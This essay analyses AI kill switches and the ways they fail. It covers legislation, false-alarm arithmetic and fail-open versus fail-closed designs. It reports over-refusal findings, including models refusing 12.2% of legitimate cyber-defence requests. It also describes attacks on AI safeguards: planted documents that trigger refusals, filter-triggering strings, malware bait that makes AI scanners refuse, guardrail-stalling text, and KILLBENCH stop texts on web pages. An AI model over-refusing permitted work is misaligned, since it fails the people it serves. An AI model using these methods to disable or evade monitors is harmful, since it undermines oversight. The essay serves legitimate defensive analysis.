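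General-purpose models such as Claude come under other articles of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack, but the Act does not expressly require a stop button for them. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can hold a structured dialogue with them first. The Act also counts serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, so a false stop that caused such disruption might qualify.

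Britain has no comparable law for AI models. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate the security of data centres and let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. Ministers could conceivably use this power to make a data centre operator disconnect a dangerous model. But operators often don't know what their customers' servers are running, so they might have to disconnect many other services too.

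### Abuse, error and delay

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, argues that the June suspension shows why a law is needed. The government "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would offer graduated measures and is supported by several AI safety groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill would not repeal the export-control power, so a future government could still use it.

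Lieu compares the power to a product recall. That is a fair argument for giving the government some authority over dangerous products, but owners can usually keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, while an order to stop inference would take the product from everybody at once. Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to be able to shut their systems down, but most of the disagreement is about who should be allowed to give the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

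The Pentagon dispute gives the fear of political abuse a real basis. Judge Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. About three months after those officials acted, the same administration suspended the company's best models under an unpublished order. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, since the Amazon report was real and the controls ended within three weeks, but outsiders can't rule out retaliation while the order stays secret.

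A government can benefit from such a power without using it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, and Bove describes the risk of another switch-off as a threat to those plans. A company in that position might well hesitate to criticise the government. Because the bill defines incidents, requires a report to Congress and provides a route to a court, it would make such pressure harder to apply than a private letter does. Also requiring an independent body to approve each order would help more, but it would slow the process somewhat.

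Supporters have a good reason for keeping an order in force during an appeal, because an AI agent can do enormous damage in the hours a court needs to read the papers. Let p be the chance that an order is justified, H the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and C the daily harm from stopping a healthy one. Keeping the order in force makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Even if only one order in ten is justified, the stop is worthwhile if H is more than nine times C. That could easily be true of a model that is breaking into hospital computers, but it is much less plausible for a model with a weakness that older models share.

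The case for keeping the order in force should also change as evidence arrives. On the first evening, officials may have little more than one alarming report. A few days later they should be able to show whether the danger is real, and if they can't, it is probably less likely to be real than it first seemed. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. A mistaken shutdown would then usually last days instead of weeks, although a judge who misunderstood the evidence might let a justified order expire while the danger continued.

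## Automatic triggers that attackers can set off

An AI agent can do damage before an engineer has read the alert or a judge has read the court papers. Operators therefore let software trigger some stops automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Anyone who can influence what the software measures can then cause a stop by making a healthy system look dangerous, without a stolen key or a forged command.

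### Wrong passwords

Account lockout is a familiar example. To stop thieves from guessing passwords, many sites disable an account after, say, five wrong attempts. But someone who knows only the username can lock the owner out by typing five wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, entry CWE-645 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, covers lockouts so easy to trigger that attackers can use them to deny service to legitimate users.

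The weakness still appears in new reports. GCVE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a July 2025 case in Mitsubishi Electric's MELSEC iQ-F controllers, which run industrial equipment. A remote attacker without an account could temporarily lock out legitimate users by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

One remedy that GCVE lists is to check the network address of each attempt as well as the login name, so that the site blocks the guesser and not the owner. This works less well against an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers, each with its own address. Another remedy is to lengthen the lockout as wrong guesses accumulate. This slows down a thief, but it also lets someone who only wants to cause trouble keep the owner locked out for longer.

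Account lockout is especially awkward for a kill switch because an attacker can use it during an emergency to keep the engineers authorised to trigger the switch out of their accounts.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Automatic triggers cause many false stops even without an attacker, because dangerous events are rare. Suppose an AI company runs 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its automatic trigger stops 90% of the dangerous sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it stops 9 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, so only about 0.09% of its stops are justified.

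This detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, but harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. Raising detection to 100% would add one justified stop a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million for half of all stops to be justified.

A second check helps much more. Suppose the company sends each flagged session to another detector with the same error rates, and stops the session only if both flag it. The results depend on whether the detectors make independent mistakes.

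| Stops per day | One check | Two independent checks | Second check repeats half of the first's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Harmless sessions | 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 0.09% | 45% | 0.16% |

With independent checks, the company misses about one more dangerous session a day but avoids nearly all the false stops. It also becomes practical for people to review the alarms. At five minutes each, 18 alarms would take an hour and a half a day, compared with 833 hours for 10,000. The last column is more realistic if both detectors are language models, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

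An attacker can cause many more false shutdowns by planting alarming text on a web page. Suppose 100,000 of the sessions read the page, and the text sets off each check 90% of the time. If both checks read the page, the company stops 81,000 harmless sessions. If the second check examines only the agent's actions, such as which files it opened and which servers it contacted, the text doesn't affect that check directly. At its usual error rate, the second check would confirm only about 90 of the alarms. To defeat this arrangement, the attacker's text also has to get the agent to do something suspicious, such as trying to open a forbidden file. That is harder, but agents sometimes follow instructions they find on web pages.

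The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be far too low for some users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. The models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent prompts without them. If 1% of the sessions in the example came from such defenders, they alone would add about 12,000 false stops a day.

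### Filters that reject harmless requests

A safety filter, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, stops only one request at a time, but an attacker who can set it off on every request a user makes can cut that user off completely.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that would make a filter reject almost any harmless request. Their program started with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it, favouring versions that still set off the filter but were shorter and less obviously harmful. The test requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems.

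Adding a string of about 30 characters to harmless requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter whose parameters anyone can download, block more than 97% of them. The first version of Llama Guard was harder to set off, so the developers apparently did not prioritise resistance to false alarms. The attacker has to get the string into the victim's requests, for instance by altering a template file on the victim's computer. Someone with that much access could often just break the software, but a refusal looks like ordinary caution by the AI company and might take longer to trace.

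The attack was much weaker against commercial models, whose parameters Zhang and colleagues could not use. It blocked at most 53% of requests to GPT-3.5 and less than 16% to GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. In 2024, these results gave reason to hope that better models would solve the problem.

The two countermeasures tested reduced the attack's success, but they left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests. The filter also rejected more than 10% of harmless requests even without an attack. At 10 million harmless requests a day, that would be more than a million false stops.

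### Planted documents

Many AI services search a collection of documents before they answer, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker may be able to set off a trigger in such a service by publishing a review or editing a wiki page, without access to the victim's computer.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested whether planting one document in the collection an AI service searches could make it refuse to answer a particular question. The document began with the question so that the search would find it. The rest was 50 tokens (words or parts of words), meaningless at first. A program replaced tokens one at a time and kept the changes that moved the service's answer closer to a refusal. The tests used six open models and 100 questions from each of two collections, one with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other with 8.8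 million web documents.

Depending on the model and set-up, the planted document blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the service had previously answered. It never came up in searches for other questions, so an attacker could suppress one answer without causing a noticeable general outage. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a business owner might use this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

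Documents made for one of the six models blocked at most 19% of questions when the service used another. An attacker therefore had to test documents on the target itself, which meant sending it many questions. Models that scored higher on a standard safety benchmark also tended to be more vulnerable, possibly because the benchmark rewards reluctance to give risky answers.

By 2026, this method had become much less effective, but a more effective one had replaced it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested both methods on nine models with three sets of questions. Against GPT-5.2, the 2024 method blocked 20% to 25% of questions, but only 5% to 7% when an ordinary filter screened new documents first. The new method blocked 69% to 95% without the filter and 68% to 76% with it.

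The new documents are ordinary prose, with no meaningless strings or instructions. They attach an invented risk to the subject of the question, such as a court order against disclosure, so that answering seems harmful. An AI model writes them and tests them on another model, without contacting the target. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, still blocked 83% of questions on GPT-5.2.

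Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse much the same things. A company that buys its second check from a different developer may therefore gain little protection. But each document blocks only one question, so an attacker would have to write and plant a great many to cause a broad outage.

### Making the monitor stop

For a time, a published string could end a Claude session. Anthropic had put it in its documentation so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), written in the voice of an AI agent, recounts that somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that its session ended every time it read the page. The story is hard to verify, but Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* demonstrates the same effect with a file.

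If an application stored the conversation and resent it with each new request, the string stayed in the history and every later request failed too. The outage lasted until somebody removed the string or started a new conversation. Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026. A known string is also easy to filter out. Text that merely resembles a forbidden request is harder to filter because it can take endless forms, and attackers already use it.

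*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious software package whose main file began with text about weapons. The text, which had no effect when the program ran, was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file, so that it would not report the malware further down. Cohen's team at JFrog, a software security company, gave the file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware.

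In the blocked cases, the model sometimes began to describe the malware correctly before the filter deleted its answer. ESET, another security company, found similar bait in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The bait works only if the scanner treats a refusal as a clean result. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, notes that conventional detection methods still work on such files.

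A company that uses an AI monitor to trigger its kill switch has the same weakness. If planted text makes the monitor refuse to continue, the monitor wrongly stops, and the switch fails to trigger when it is needed.

Attackers can also delay a monitor. Many agents have to wait before each action while a second model, called a guardrail, checks that the action is safe. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembled a longer version of the guardrail's safety checklist, and the guardrail worked through all the extra items. This made its reasoning 13 to 63 times longer on models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Six older methods, which mostly try to distract a model with puzzles or odd strings, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20% in a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

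In a simulated online shop, an agent completed five of ten tasks without an attack. When the system blocked any action that the guardrail had not judged within 30 seconds, the attack stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the system allowed such actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, but it submitted a payment during a task in which 10 of the 11 checks had timed out. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the drop from five to three, but the attack's effect on blocked actions is clear enough.

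The delay also spread to agents that had not read the planted text. In a test where four agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the others waited about two minutes.

Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow the planted checklist more faithfully, but their evidence is mixed. In the shop test, the planted text made GPT-4o-mini 28 times slower but DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, only 7 times slower. Extra checks did not help when they all processed the same text. One desktop guardrail ran three checks on every action, and the attack increased their combined time from 12 seconds to 179. To get that result, however, the testers had to force the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which planted text alone could not do.

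### KILLBENCH

Website owners control what other people's agents read on their sites, even though they can't log in to those agents and switch them off. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can halt an agent that is doing harm.

The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. Each prompt disguises a harmful request with one of ten known jailbreak patterns, because agents tended to refuse the most openly harmful requests before reaching the text. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Some read pages only as text, some also used images, and some had instructions to ignore anything on a page that told them to stop. Another agent ran on a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

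Lee and colleagues compared four texts:

- a direct order to stop
- a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws
- a string that a program had optimised to cause refusals
- AutoGuard, a text chosen by an automated search for wording that leads agents to judge their own task illegitimate

The text was placed on the second page each agent opened so that every agent that had not already refused would read it. Real agents may skip that page or cut the text short, which would lower their halt rates.

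Each run had one of four outcomes. The agent refused before reading the text, halted immediately after reading it, halted after doing part of the task, or never halted. The main score is the percentage of agents that halted immediately, out of those that had not already refused. If 40 of 100 agents refuse on their own and 30 of the remaining 60 halt immediately after reading the text, the score is 50%. Including the refusals in the total would make the text look ineffective on a model that refused most tasks anyway.

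The benchmark also includes 250 harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues ran these with the same texts in place, but only on GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents that halted at once (average score) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages in the middle column. AutoGuard halted 98% of the Grok-4.3 agents that used images. Across all four texts, the average score was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. The legal warning halted 73% of the text-only GPT-5.2 agents and almost none of those without safety training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between AutoGuard and the direct order is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

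The last column shows that the same method can halt legitimate agents. A direct order stopped nearly all useful work. Even the optimised string, which hardly affected malicious agents, lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 30 percentage points. AutoGuard was the most selective of the effective texts, but it still reduced legitimate agents' successes by almost three quarters.

Most visitors to a website are harmless, which makes this worse. If one visiting agent in 1,000 is malicious, the GPT-5.2 results imply that AutoGuard would prevent more than 1,100 legitimate tasks from being completed for each malicious agent it halted immediately. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. That would spare agents that are only browsing, but it could still stop shopping agents, which have to reach the payment page to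 buy anything.

Anyone who can post a review or comment on a website, not only its owner, might put the same text in front of agents. A shop could also use it to keep out agents that compare prices. Malicious users can prepare by telling their agents to ignore such text. On Grok-4.3, these instructions cut the share of agents that AutoGuard halted at once from 71% to 31%. Criminals who expect the text will add the instructions, but honest companies may not think to, so the switch could end up stopping mostly legitimate agents.

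### What the defences cost

One defence is to separate instructions from data by putting a web page or file inside a marked block and telling the model to treat everything in the block as material to examine. Cohen recommends this for malware scanners, although he and ESET both point out that current models can't reliably tell instructions from data. The defence should help most against direct instructions, and probably less against the documents that Li and colleagues planted, because these contain only false information.

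If the separation worked perfectly, it would also disable the kind of kill switch that KILLBENCH tests, since an agent that ignored orders on web pages would ignore orders to stop that appeared there. Most operators would still benefit, because they have their own channel for controlling their agents and lose nothing by closing one that strangers can use. Website owners trying to stop other people's agents would lose the most.

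Operators can also treat a monitor's refusal as a missing result. Cohen advises sending the file to conventional analysis or to a person, and treating the bait as evidence against the file. For ordinary refusals, Anthropic now suggests that developers retry the request on a fallback model. This keeps the service running after a false alarm, but it also gives a dangerous request a second chance. The fallback may also refuse for the same reason.

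Limiting the scope of each automatic stop reduces the harm from false alarms more reliably. The 10 million daily sessions in the earlier example might belong to 20,000 business accounts with 500 sessions each. If each false alarm stops one session, customers lose 0.1% of their sessions. If it suspends the whole account, each account has only a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting through the day without a false alarm, and the company would wrongly suspend about 7,900 accounts a day.

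If a stop ends only the flagged session, a malicious user can start another. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous sessions has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten attempts. The company could suspend an account only after three alarms in a day, which would reduce wrongful suspensions to about 290. But, as with account lockout, an attacker could still get a customer suspended by getting the customer's agents to read a planted page three times in a day.

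A person should usually confirm any stop that affects many customers before it takes effect. If a rule automatically shut down a model after 50,000 alarms in a day, the usual 10,000 would never trigger it, but the planted page in the earlier example would. But confirmation takes time, and ESET warns that attackers may exploit the delay by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. Attackers could also flood the reviewers with false alarms to hide a real one.

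The reviewers also need different evidence from the detector's. If they see only the planted text, they may well confirm the stop, whereas seeing what each agent read and did gives them a chance of noticing within a few minutes that nearly all the alarms came from sessions that had opened the same web page.

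## Switches that act when a signal is lost

Some kill switches act when a message fails to arrive. An attacker can set these off by cutting a cable or jamming a radio, whereas attacks that use forged commands, stolen keys or planted documents all send something to the system. Other switches ignore a missing message, so cutting the same cable can keep a real stop command from reaching them.

### Dead man's switches

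A dead man's switch stops a machine when its operator stops doing something, such as holding a handle. It became common on trams and underground trains in the early 20th century because many had only one driver, and nobody else could brake if the driver collapsed. Letting go of the handle cuts the power and applies the brakes.

A dead man's switch fails if something other than the operator keeps it from triggering. Near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver died of a heart attack in 2003 and his slumped body kept the pedal down. To guard against this, many trains also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver does not respond. Some boaters tie the engine's kill cord to the boat instead of to themselves because it is more convenient, and a few have died as a result.

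The driver's response is a keep-alive signal, and a remote server can send a similar signal to a machine. A system that stops when it loses its control signal, such as a train that brakes when the driver doesn't respond, is fail-closed, while one that keeps running is fail-open. Poland's radio-stop is fail-open because trains keep running when the radio is silent.

Blocking the signal causes an outage in a fail-closed system, which would help a competitor who wants to take an AI service offline. In a fail-open system, it disables the safeguard instead, which would help somebody running smuggled chips.

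### Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia suddenly shut down or would not start. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) attributes the problem to the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-fitted security module that could immobilise the car when it lost its connection. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, received a surge of service requests from 28 November. Some owners got their cars working again by rebooting or disabling the module.

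According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the cars' anti-theft system treated lost reception as an attempted theft. This is plausible because Porsche's *Car Connect Services* lists jamming among the signs of theft it detects. If the system ignored a lost signal, a thief could defeat it with a jammer.

It is unclear why so many Porsches in Russia lost their satellite connection at once. A Rolf representative said somebody might have done it deliberately, but The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that no evidence of this has emerged. A fault at the satellite service or jamming could also be the cause. Russia often uses jamming against Ukrainian drones, although it usually targets navigation signals. The cars failed within days of one another in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities,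 which suggests a problem with something they shared. Even if somebody did act deliberately, they may not have sent a stop command, since cutting the connection would have had the same effect.

### Browsers that ignored a missing answer

Web browsers were designed the opposite way. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site, so the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. For years, browsers checked for revocation by contacting the authority's server. If the server didn't respond, most browsers loaded the page anyway.

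Browsers had good reasons not to be fail-closed. If they had been, a breakdown at one certificate authority could have blocked every site that used its certificates. Hotel and airport networks also often block outside traffic until a guest logs in, so a browser might have been unable to check the login page.

But a thief who can intercept a victim's connection to the real site can usually block the revocation query too, so the check usually failed to stop such an attack. In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making these queries by default that year.

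Browsers now rely more on lists of revoked certificates that they download in advance. If the browser already has the list, blocking the network during the attack doesn't help the thief. Chrome's list covers only selected revocations, while Firefox introduced a compressed list in 2025 that covers nearly all of them.

Authorities are also issuing certificates that expire sooner. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, shut down its revocation-query service in 2025 and offers certificates that last about six days. A thief cannot use one of these for longer than that, even by blocking revocation messages. But a site that cannot renew its certificate eventually becomes unreachable, so short lifetimes bring back some of the risk of a fail-closed system, although the authority has a few days to repair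 an outage before sites start to fail.

### WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web domain with a long, meaningless name, and quit if it got an answer. Its creators may have meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer requests for any domain. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain to track infections and found that he had stopped most new ones.

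The malware was fail-open because it ran unless the domain answered. Within about a week, attackers were flooding the domain with traffic from hijacked devices, apparently to revive the outbreak. The domain stayed online, but any organisation that had blocked it as suspicious had disabled the kill switch on its own network.

A kill switch for a runaway AI agent would have a similar weakness if the agent stopped only when one server sent it a command. Anyone who wanted the agent to continue would just need to keep that server offline.

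### A message every minute

Nitzberg proposed to Hall a keep-alive signal of one message a minute to each data-centre chip. This would avoid this weakness by making the chips fail-closed, meaning that they stop when the messages stop. The authorities could shut the chips down without knowing where they were. Blocking the channel would stop a runaway AI instead of protecting it.

Networks sometimes lose messages, which can cause false stops. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip expects one message a minute, or 525,600 a year, and that the network loses 0.1% of them, independently of one another. If the chip stops after k missed messages in a row, the expected number of false stops a year is about 525,600 × 0.001ᵏ.

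| Missed messages before a stop | False stops per chip per year | False stops per year among 100,000 chips | Longest delay to a real stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 53 million | 1 minute |
| 2 | 0.53 | 53,000 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 53 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 4 minutes |

With a limit of three, one chip would stop falsely about once in 1,900 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would still have about one false stop a week. That could be a nuisance, because training a large model uses thousands of chips in step and losing one can interrupt the whole run. Raising the limit to four makes a chip wait only one more minute before stopping and cuts false stops in the fleet to one in 19 years.

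These figures depend heavily on losses being independent. Networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when a cable is loose or a router restarts. If the network still lost 0.1% of messages, but each loss had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 526 losses a year would come in about 263 bursts. A quarter of those bursts would last at least three messages, so each chip would stop falsely about 66 times a year instead of 0.0005 times.

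An outage at the issuer, the body that sends the messages, is worse still because it is a common-cause failure: every chip misses the same messages. In a four-hour outage, each chip would miss 240 messages in a row. If chips stop after three missed messages, the whole fleet would stop within three minutes.

### How long to wait

The chips can survive a four-hour outage only if their grace period, the time they keep running without a message, is longer than four hours. But then stopping them deliberately by withholding messages would also take more than four hours, instead of Nitzberg's minute.

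To compare grace periods, suppose that a false stop of the whole fleet costs $50 million. A real emergency comes once in ten years and does $20 million of damage for every hour the chips keep running. The issuer has four outages a year that last longer than five minutes, one a year longer than an hour, one in five years longer than four hours, and one in fifty years longer than a day.

| Grace period | Yearly cost of false stops | Yearly cost of delayed real stops | Total |
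|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $200 million | $0.2 million | $200 million |
| 1 hour | $50 million | $2 million | $52 million |
| 4 hours | $10 million | $8 million | $18 million |
| 24 hours | $1 million | $48 million | $49 million |

Four hours is the best of these choices. If a runaway system did $500 million of damage an hour, one hour would be best, at a cost of about $100 million a year. That is still expensive, so the issuer would do better to make its own outages rarer.

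It could also send an ordinary signed stop command and keep the missing-message rule as a backup. If the command reached the chips immediately in 95% of emergencies, the cost of delay would fall by 95%, and the 24-hour grace period would become the cheapest, at $3.4 million a year. This works well against accidents but helps much less against someone who controls the chips' network connection, because that person can block the command every time and keep using the chips for the whole grace period.

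Attackers can also cause outages at the issuer. If the grace period were three minutes, they could stop every chip by briefly flooding the issuer with traffic. A 24-hour grace period would require them to keep the issuer offline for a day while engineers and police worked against them.

The issuer's private key is another single point of failure. Someone who steals the key can sign fresh messages and keep chips running after the authorities have tried to stop them. If the issuer loses its only copy, every chip stops when the grace period ends, perhaps permanently. Several issuers with separate keys would guard against this loss if a message from any one of them could keep the chips running. But the chips would then stop only after every issuer stopped sending messages, so someone with one stolen key could still prevent a shutdown.

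### Licences that expire

In what researchers call offline licensing, a chip could instead store a licence that lets it run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner installs a new one. The owner can fetch the new licence on another computer and carry it to the data centre, so the chips never have to go online.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, proposed something similar to prevent smuggling. He wanted rules that would stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

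In a 2024 design for offline licensing, the researcher James Petrie listed three security features that the chip needs. It must run only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, or the owner could install a version that skips the licence check. It must refuse older firmware, which might lack the check. It also needs protected memory, so that the owner can't reset the record of licences the chip has already used. Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 chip probably had these features already. Someone with the right equipment could still physically tamper with a chip, but might struggle to do so on thousands of them.

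Each licence must also name one chip, or a smuggler could copy a valid licence to all the other chips. The target field in a stop command prevents the same kind of attack.

With 30-day licences that expire on different days, a ban on renewals would take 15 days on average to stop a chip, and up to 30 days to stop them all. That is too slow to stop an agent breaking into a hospital's computers tonight, but it might be good enough against smugglers, who need their chips to work for years. The long licence also protects honest owners from outages at the issuer. If they renew a week before expiry, their chips keep working unless the outage lasts longer than a week.

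If a chip can run for 30 days without contact, however, an owner who expects a ban can renew every chip's licence just before the ban starts. A shorter licence reduces this problem but brings back the risk from outages. A licence that limits the amount of computing instead of the time has a further drawback in an emergency, because a chip that has stood idle for months may still have its full allowance.

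### Location and usage controls

Other designs check where a chip is. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains that the chip would exchange messages with a server, which would use the time they took to estimate how far away the chip was. Tim Fist, a former engineer, said this could show which country the chip was in.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless someone has extracted its secret key and put it in another device.

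Making a nearby chip look distant is much easier. An attacker who delays the reply by 20 milliseconds raises the upper limit on the chip's distance from 1,000 kilometres to 3,000, and the server can no longer rule out that the chip has left the country. If the check only produces a report, an inspector can visit the data centre and find the chip where it should be, but if a failed check automatically disables the chip, the attacker can shut down a legitimate data centre by slowing its traffic.

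Usage controls would limit what a chip does, for example by preventing it from joining thousands of others to train a large model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses how ready such measures are. It rates usage controls and location tracking built into the hardware as "low", meaning that even working prototypes are lacking. It rates data-centre controls, which include kill switches for the chips, as "high". These controls work only if authorities know where the data centre is and can get inside, so they don't help with hidden chips.

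The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports chip tracking, is more optimistic. It says prototypes of location checks already work on H100 chips. Both assessments can be right, because the prototypes run in software, while Barnett and colleagues rated secure hardware features. A software check is quicker to introduce but easier for a determined owner to remove.

### Nvidia's objection

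Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, opposes any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. Hackers or hostile states could exploit a hidden switch built into all of them.

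The company published this in August 2025, when it was under pressure from China. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the backdoor existed and cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the US government could have obtained. A researcher found a way round the government's access, and the project failed.

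Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that Washington can switch off. But the security argument against a switch that works on every chip is sound. Someone who took control of it could cause a far larger outage than any single AI company could, and a flaw in the hardware might be fixable only by replacing the chips.

One reply is that a law could cover only data-centre chips, which would leave out most scanners and cars. Another is that a location check can't disable anything by itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chips already report their temperature and power consumption, so a software location check would need little technical change. These replies answer much of the objection to tracking, but not the objection to Nitzberg's switch, which has to be able to stop the chip.

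The industry also disputes whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

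### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal is the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). As introduced in May 2025, it would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the commerce secretary to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. If the secretary judged any of the methods studied appropriate, exporters would have had to add them.

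Later versions were milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. In June, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

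Huizenga's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the secretary a year to require some means of detecting illegal diversion. This could be location checks by message, inspections, inventories sworn to by a trusted company, or any other method the secretary finds convincing. The text no longer includes the study of ways to modify a chip's functionality.

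The text also says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's wording is weaker because it doesn't expressly forbid a kill switch, although a chipmaker could argue in court that Congress meant to rule it out.

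By 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the final wording follows Huizenga's, the law would not create a kill switch for AI or apply to chips in the United States, where many of the most powerful models run.

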